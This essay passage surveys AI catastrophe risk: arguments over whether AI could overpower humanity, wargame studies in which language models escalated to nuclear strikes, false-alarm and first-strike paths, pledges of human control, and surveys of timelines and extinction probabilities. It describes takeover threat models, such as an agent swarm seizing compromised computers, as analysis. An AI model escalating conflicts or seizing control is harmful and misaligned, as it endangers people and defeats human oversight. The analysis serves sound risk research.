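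Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a different argument about the same missing step. The title refers to the CNN presenter who interviewed Coxon. Marcus believes Coxon's account of what people at the companies think, and he expects superintelligence to exist eventually. But he argues that superintelligence with a motive to kill every human would not necessarily succeed, and he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction give a sophisticated explanation of how the machines would win. He thinks these people underestimate humans and know nothing about how war works, although they are implicitly predicting the largest war in history.

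This objection is strong against a forecast that everyone will be dead by 2030, but weaker against the claim that people could lose control. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, points out that conquerors rarely kill the whole population. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to pursue any other goals.

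The Observatory is right that RAND measured the harder task. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb the next city. An AI would need a comparable threat, and the closest anyone has predicted for the near future is an attack on computer networks. Dario Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet by controlling large numbers of compromised computers. That could do enormous damage to hospitals, banks and power grids. To keep control, the swarm would also have to stop people from disconnecting and rebuilding those computers, or persuade enough people not to try.

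## Nuclear war: the ways AI is said to bring it about

In April 2023 news stories reported that 36% of experts feared AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The figure comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models come from. In it, 36% agreed that the decisions of AI systems could plausibly lead, before the century ends, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The question used nuclear war only as a measure of severity, not as the event AI might cause.

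The survey question used nuclear war only as a measure of how bad the catastrophe had to be, so someone thinking of an engineered pandemic could agree. Someone who put the chance at 1% could also agree, because the question was only whether such a catastrophe was plausible. The respondents never saw the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe", which comes from a short label in the write-up.

The 36% is a share of only those who took a side, out of 327 people, so it represents at most 118 researchers. Michael and colleagues calculate that they reached about 5% of the active authors in the field. Americans were overrepresented, and many respondents had found the survey through Twitter. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

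Some respondents complained that all-out nuclear war was far too high a bar and said they would have agreed with a milder statement, so the 36% may understate how many were seriously worried about AI. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions at all, since people choose the data, the design and how the systems are used. The survey provides no evidence about how AI might lead to a nuclear war.

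### From a satellite signal to a launch order

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders a launch. In the United States, satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and radars later track the warheads. Officers judge whether the signals show a real attack and brief the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike and would usually choose from plans the military has prepared. Crews then check that the order is authentic before they fire.

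A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. After detection, assessment and briefing, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. The system also has to meet two competing requirements: the weapons must always fire when the president orders it, even during an attack, and must never fire otherwise.

AI could contribute to nuclear war at several points. SIPRI (2019), a report by the Stockholm peace research institute, deals separately with early warning, command and control, weapons delivery, and non-nuclear operations. In all four of the paths described below, a person gives the order to launch. The film plot in which a machine takes control of the missiles and fires them is a lesser worry. According to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), which announced RAND's study of the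 subject, such doomsday machines are unlikely, and the danger is that AI encourages people to take "potentially apocalyptic risks".

### Advice that leans toward escalation

The simplest path starts with a leader who relies on AI advice. Suppose a rival attacks an air base, and the president's staff ask a language model to compare the possible responses. For this to end in nuclear war, the staff have to use such a system in a crisis, its advice has to favour escalation, and the leader has to follow it. Almost all the experiments study the second condition, the advice.

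In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors published an early test of five now-obsolete language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of a single model ran eight invented countries for two simulated weeks. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so those results are weak evidence about the products people use.

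Max Lamparth and co-authors made a more useful comparison by giving the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to language models and to 214 national security experts. The two groups' responses broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The models' choices also differed little whether the simulated team members were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the models would have used nuclear weapons.

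### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the study that brought the subject to public attention, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

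Payne counted tactical nuclear use, meaning at least one limited strike, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). A side threatened a strategic attack in 16 games, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The opponent de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and strikes only 25% of the time.

Axios presents this as a taste for nuclear weapons in its headline, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), and Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, mention other headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. The simulation paper had not been peer reviewed, as Live Science reports in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

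The 95% figure may be somewhat too high. Payne gives every action a number and appears to count anything from 450 upward as tactical nuclear use, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, not strikes. He mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three different games in which nobody went on to use a nuclear weapon, the correct figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

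Only one of the three all-out wars was chosen deliberately, by Gemini. The other two began after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, because the simulation included accidents that turned a nuclear-level choice into a more extreme one in 5–15% of cases. The post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that both games then ended immediately, so nobody could find out what the model would have done on learning of the mistake.

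### What the rules rewarded

The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after one side had used a smaller nuclear weapon. A model could also win if the other side surrendered, and civilian deaths did not appear among the conditions for winning or losing.

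Some of the instructions also encouraged the use of nuclear weapons, and they would have influenced a human player who wanted to win in the same way. In one scenario, the model was told that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, it was told that its government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered".

Payne fairly answers that models under the same rules behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight games with one. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But real crises also have deadlines, and a test without one would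 have made GPT-5.2 look safe.

Payne offers two explanations for the models' readiness to use tactical weapons. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Or people may be less restrained than they think, because no crisis between great powers since 1945 has put the taboo on nuclear weapons under enough pressure to break it. His games can't show which explanation is right, because no people played them. Some evidence comes from the political scientist Reid Pauly, who studied records of American wargames from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

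### GPT-5.2 in three tests

Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament exactly, but two later studies, both from August 2026, also tested GPT-5.2.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a board game. The model advises a country that has already armed its nuclear weapons, while its rival has none. Launching destroys the rival and wins the game at once, with no possible retaliation. Touchent used a board game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

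For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues had specialists in international relations write 151 situations, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. In the crisis situations, a model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and a nuclear strike. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models.

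| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power against another model | Reached the tactical level in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | Reached it in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Advise a country that can win at once by launching | Chose to launch in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Chose a nuclear strike in under 2% of answers |

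The same model can therefore appear aggressive or restrained, depending on the test. Any single percentage for how often "AI" would use nuclear weapons, including the 95%, depends on both the model and the rules it was given. Jensen and colleagues' situations are closer to real policy questions than the two games are, and in them all eight models almost always avoided a strike. The models threatened one much more often, in 8–22% of answers depending on the model.

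The advice also changed for reasons that should not matter. On 24% of the crisis prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some of its five attempts but not in others. A staff officer who asked only once could brief the president on a nuclear threat that the same system might leave out if asked again. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but 17% in Japanese when the two countries were evenly matched. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93% in a game it was already winning.

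Some variation between countries may be reasonable, since real states have different policies. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Without human answers to the same questions, nobody can say which differences are mistakes.

The experiments therefore support the claim that AI advice can favour escalation, but only under some conditions, which nobody can yet list in advance. The least supported step is the last one, that a leader would follow such advice against the judgement of advisers and despite the obvious horror of the outcome. A game in which a model plays the leader does not test this step. AI could also influence a leader who does not follow its advice. If a system drafts the list of options and regularly includes a nuclear threat, the leader may come to see such threats as routine.

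### False alarms and too little time

Computers raised false nuclear alarms long before generative AI. On 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" flashed on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The satellite system reported first one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

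On this path, AI misreads sensor data, officers accept the warning, and a leader orders retaliation before anyone discovers the mistake. AI might equally reduce the danger by recognising sunlight for what it is. Whether it would help overall depends on more than its accuracy, because a real attack is so rare. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm. If the system never misses an attack, the probability that an alarm is real is roughly

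$$P = \frac{a}{a+f}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is one in a million and *f* is one in 10,000, or about one false alarm every 27 years. Then an alarm has a 1% chance of being real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that chance rises to 9%, so ten out of eleven alarms are still false. But officers would see a false alarm only about every 270 years. With almost no experience of the system being wrong, they might trust an alarm far more than a 9% chance justifies.

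In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack on any given day might be one in a thousand, the same alarm from the older system would be 91% likely to be real. A false alarm would therefore be most believable when it could do the most harm. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

Developers of such a system would also have to train and test the AI on simulations, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. The system would face its first real attack, or its first truly deceptive false alarm, without having been trained on a real example of either. An enemy or a third party could try to fool it with false data.

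The weakest step in this path is that the mistake has to get past every other check. In November 1979, a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack, and officers dismissed it after other sensors detected no missiles. Such checks take time, and a conventional war in which AI directs drones and cyberattacks could leave less of it, particularly if those attacks had already blinded some of the satellites. Haste is therefore a more serious danger than a modest increase in the error rate.

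### Finding every submarine and missile truck

States put missiles on submarines and on trucks that move around to protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) based their warning about deterrence on a series of expert workshops. Their two main examples were AI for detecting, tracking and targeting weapons and AI as a trusted adviser, according to the abstract that OODA Loop reproduces. They thought the danger could arise "even with only modest rates of technical progress".

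In one scenario, one side uses AI to find its rival's launchers in vast amounts of sonar data and satellite images collected by sensors, and comes to believe that it can destroy them all. In a crisis, that side strikes first, or its rival fears that it will and fires before losing its weapons.

A successful first strike is extremely demanding. If the attacker finds and destroys each of *n* launchers with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

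$$P = q^n$$

With ten submarines at sea and a 95% chance of destroying each, the attacker destroys all ten only 60% of the time. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it needs a 99.9% chance against each. An American missile submarine carries up to 20 missiles with several warheads each, so one that survives could destroy dozens of the attacker's cities. The attempts may not be independent, because a single breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine, or a single unforeseen countermeasure could hide them all.

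AI can also help a state hide its weapons. Geist later argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that decoys and false signals could keep confusing an enemy searching for them. The argument is stronger for large arsenals, because a state with a dozen mobile launchers has much less room for error than Russia or the United States.

AI therefore seems unlikely to make a first strike against a major power look safe any time soon. Fear of such a strike is a more plausible cause of war, because a state can believe it might be vulnerable even when it isn't. It could respond by building more missiles, by letting local commanders fire without orders from the capital, or by planning to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. The last two would make any false alarm far more dangerous. But a frightened government could choose to build more missiles instead, which is expensive but doesn't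 start a war.

Geist and Lohn also considered benefits. Better analysis of a rival's actions could show a government that no attack is coming, which would make war less likely.

### Attacking data centres to stop a superintelligence

The newest path to nuclear war begins with a race to build superintelligence. The best-known account is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate everyone else, perhaps by making its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. They say rivals would sabotage the project before that happened, beginning with spying and covert hacking and going as far as physical attacks on data centres.

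Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They don't predict nuclear war, and hope the threat of sabotage will discourage anyone from racing ahead. They also suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But by their argument, nuclear war could still follow if deterrence fails, a rival bombs the data centres, the state that owns them retaliates, and both sides keep escalating.

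The forecaster Peter Wildeford objects to the analogy with nuclear deterrence because an AI project, unlike a missile launch, has no obvious moment at which it becomes intolerable to a rival. The rival might strike too early, too late or at the wrong building, and a successful attack might only delay the project if copies of the model survived elsewhere. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr at RAND have also questioned the analogy.

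Events in 2026 support Wildeford's first point. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less and might assume the worst.

The largest gap is between wanting to stop a project and attacking a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. A government could decide differently if it believed that superintelligence would permanently end its independence. But it would have to be very sure of that to accept an immediate, serious risk of nuclear war, and cyber sabotage would be less dangerous.

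### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

The most prominent promise came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was a sentence in a summary of the meeting, not a treaty, and it gave neither side a way to check on the other. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear decision, but it set no penalty for breaking that policy.

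The United Nations General Assembly went further in late 2025, adopting a resolution that demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes for the resolution, nine against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine countries that voted against it have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

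Four of those six have promised human control, so their votes don't show that they want machines to launch missiles. But the resolution covers whole systems, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the final decision, so a government could fully comply with the statement and still let AI interpret the radar, rank the threats and write the options. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further by promising human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The word "critical" leaves it unclear whether that includes a language model that summarises intelligence.

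Statements in 2026 repeated the principle of human control but added no means of enforcing it. India told a General Assembly committee on 19 October that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a UN conference in December, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 75 countries have ratified, called for human control and also warned about AI in early-warning systems. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

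Even a treaty would be difficult to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell which software an officer consults. Governments also have a reason to automate. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible, because a leader would have less chance to back down. A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might find that attractive.

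### Why a person may approve anyway

Requiring human approval helps only if the person is able and willing to refuse. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine without checking it enough. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and co-authors, students monitored instruments in a flight simulation, some with a computer that flagged important events. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who relied on it missed the event 41% of the time. Students without the computer missed only 3%, although both groups had the same accurate instruments.

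This kind of mistake has killed people. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew approved the shot, and both airmen in the jet died. A British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. Throughout, a person had the kind of control that most governments' promises require.

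An officer or president facing a nuclear warning would be in a similar position, with a few more minutes and far more at stake. Rejecting a true warning could mean losing the missiles and the chance to retaliate, and the person would have to justify overruling a system that had probably been right in every exercise. They could know that the system makes mistakes and still be unable to tell whether this warning was false.

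Petrov could reject the computer's warning partly because the radars gave him separate evidence. If AI combined satellite and radar data into a single verdict, the next officer might see only "attack, 98% confidence" and have nothing to check it against. Keeping some sensors and analysts outside the AI system would preserve a separate source of evidence. Forces that can survive an attack would also allow a check, because a president who doesn't have to fire within ten minutes can wait to see whether any missiles land.

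## Where the dates and percentages come from

Every date and percentage for superintelligence or an AI takeover is somebody's judgement, because nobody has records like those an insurer uses to work out the chance of a house fire. Researchers collect these judgements through surveys and forecasting tournaments, and some people announce their own. Carlsmith's 5% is also one person's estimate, though he split it into steps that others can dispute separately.

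### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, including conference participants and the 100 most cited AI authors, and 170 answered (31%). They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". For the 50% chance, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean. One person switching from 2040 to 5000 would have raised the mean by 18 years but hardly changed the median.

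AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run larger surveys since 2016. Its questions have stayed nearly identical, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the results are comparable over time. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues took part, about 15% of those invited. The group asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a far more demanding standard than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. On the average curve, the probability reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

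The 50% date moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. In the latest survey, from December 2024, it was 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies (10%), of which it analysed 1,580.

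Because so few people replied, those who did may differ from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates in 2023, but that doesn't show what the majority who didn't reply think. The latest sample also probably includes too few employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. If people who work with unreleased models expect faster progress, a full sample would have produced a date earlier than 2042. The researchers also answered before almost everything that alarmed forecasters in 2026.

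In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Christiano and the AI Futures Project disagree with these researchers about when AI will match people, and they also expect superintelligence to follow much sooner after that.

### 2047 or 2116

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the latest one. It is strange that these dates are later than the ones for tasks, because a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but the occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and the job most likely to be automated last, which may have reminded people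 of obstacles.

The format of the question affected the forecast even when the event was the same. People who were asked for the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away. Among people who were asked for the chance within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, it was 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both formats. The first alone would have given about 2040, and the second about 2057.

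Forecasts for AGI are much earlier when the definition is looser. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22% of them said AGI already existed, while another 24% expected it within two years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the poll's definition as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is too small and too loosely chosen to represent the field, but the answers are plausible under that definition. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of general AI, and its users expect the stronger form years later.

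### What the 2026 expert panel means by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters mainly as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their forecasting record is mostly on geopolitical questions.

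The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, collected in April and May 2026, about a demanding form of AGI. The system has to be on sale and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. The institute invites a recruited panel, so there is no response rate comparable to a survey's. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 had also answered the first round in 2025.

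People often quote 2050 as the year by which experts think there is a 50% chance of AGI, but that date assumes AGI arrives this century, and the median estimate is a 20% chance that it doesn't. Someone who held exactly these median views would put the overall chance at 50% only by about 2057, when the probability conditional on AGI arriving this century reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8).

Asking what panelists will agree on avoids a dispute over who decides whether AGI has arrived, but the answers are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario. An expert who was certain that the panel would split 23 to 77 would have given the same answer. The institute corrected the wording after the blogger titotal and others objected, according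 to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

### Why the mean is three times the median

Müller and Bostrom cite an early-1970s poll of 67 computer scientists, half a century before ChatGPT, that included a question on AI takeover. About half of those who answered the question called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

AI Impacts asks what probability respondents put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and it includes outcomes in which everyone survives. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%.

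The mean is well above the median when most people give low numbers and a minority give very high ones. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.6%. Neither number describes a shared opinion, so a headline that AI researchers see a 5% or a 16% chance of doom leaves out how widely they disagree. In the latest survey, the median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18%. A quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

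In 2023 the group also asked some respondents how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 10%, double that for the general question, even though one AI-related cause can't be more likely to produce the outcome than all such causes combined. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning loss of control may have made disaster easier to imagine.

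The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a mean probability of 18% to an existential catastrophe if high-level machine intelligence is built. The mean was 24% among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, who supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and 8% among the most cited AI authors.

### Superforecasters and AI experts after months of debate

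The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether argument would bring people's estimates closer together. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers, and published the results in 2023. Participants made forecasts, explained them to one another in teams and revised them. The institute offered rewards for good forecasts and persuasive reasoning. It defined an AI catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years because of AI, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

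| Group | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | Existential catastrophe, if high-level machine intelligence exists | Not given | 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | 10% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | Not given |
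| AI experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 12% | Not given |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Not given |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 3% | Not given |

After months of discussion, the AI experts' figure for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. In spring 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

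The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon very powerful AI would arrive and how much time people would have to adapt.

It isn't obvious which group to believe. Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions that were settled quickly, often with past cases as a guide, and most of them don't work on AI. The experts know the technology, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Good forecasters can also disagree widely. According to the Irish Times, another group of nine expert forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. That is 80 times the superforecasters' figure, though for a longer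 period and a less extreme outcome.

Most people are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. The institute asked college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, and the median answer was a few percent. It showed others the odds of some very rare events and asked them to answer as "1 in X", and their median was below one in a million. People who answer 1% or 2% may often mean only "unlikely".

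### Individuals' estimates

A person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is called p(doom). Axios collected several, including 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Dario Amodei. These estimates cover different time periods, or don't state one, and they don't all refer to extinction.

The people who publish estimates are not a random sample. In 2026, Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of the leading AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more willing to agree to an interview, and that safety staff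 are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Individuals' dates can also move quickly. According to thezvi, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report on Anthropic. Two forecasters with the same evidence can still reach different dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, gives more than a 50% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gives about 20%, and his median year for full automation is 2040. Both consider this a fairly small disagreement, because even a 20% chance would require a serious plan.

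The press sometimes shortens the deadlines. Evan Hubinger's "within the next decade" becomes "this decade" in the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Irish Times uses the next football World Cup, in 2030, as the deadline for his figure of more than 10%. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would mean a risk of about 4% by then.

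### Christiano's and Hinton's figures

On 9 September 2026 Christiano estimated the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. These "all-things-considered" figures allowed for the possibility that people would slow down. He said they expressed his beliefs and the rough size of the problem, and were not the output of a model.

Two months later, in the lecture that Christiano and Wiblin published, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He said that anyone who then wanted to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He added that no quantitative model or class of similar past events could show whether the risk was 10% or 50%. His own figure of roughly 50% applied only to the fastest path, and he hoped the real probability was much lower.

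In the interview with Patel the following week, he put the chance of takeover within a year at about 10%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if development does not slow. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had changed his view because of the hundreds of new mathematical results and METR's findings. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

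Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, quotes Christiano as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that AI misalignment will disrupt a listener's normal life within a year. That estimate covers collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, so it can be higher than his takeover estimate without contradicting it.

In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton estimated a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that he has since called 10% within a decade not an unreasonable estimate. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that he found it terrifying to hear in Christiano's lectures that a takeover could come within 18 months, and that he planned to tell a group of government leaders. But he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just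 making a wild guess".

### Fifteen percent in three years or in thirty

To compare estimates for different periods, one can convert them into yearly risks. If the total risk over *n* years is *p* and every year is equally dangerous, the yearly risk is

$$r = 1-(1-p)^{1/n}$$

Christiano's September figure of 15% over three years is about 5.3% a year, and Hinton's 10–20% over 30 years is 0.35–0.74% a year. Christiano's yearly risk is 7 to 15 times as high, although the totals look similar. The outcomes also differ, since people could lose control of AI and survive.

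But neither man has reason to think the risk is spread evenly over time. An AI takeover requires very capable AI, so the danger should be small until such systems exist and then rise sharply. It could fall again if people learn to control them. Christiano's own figures are uneven, because a 4% risk in the first year and a 15% total after three years imply about 5.9% in each of the second and third years.

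The two estimates can be compatible. Someone could believe in a 15% risk over the next three years and a 20% risk over 30 if they thought most of the danger came with the arrival of superintelligence. If the world survived the first three years, the risk over the remaining 27 would then be only about 6%.

### Whether governments should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they can count craters and calculate orbits. For AI there are no comparable past cases and no established theory, so forecasters have only subjective judgement to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting what people may do based on a number that those governments can't justify to people who disagree.

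It is also nearly impossible to find out who is good at such judgements. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe, another gives 10%, and no catastrophe happens. The first gave that outcome a 99% probability and the second gave it 90%, so the outcome favours the first by a factor of only 1.1. A good record on elections and wars is some evidence of general skill, but it can't show that a person can tell a 0.1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 10% chance.

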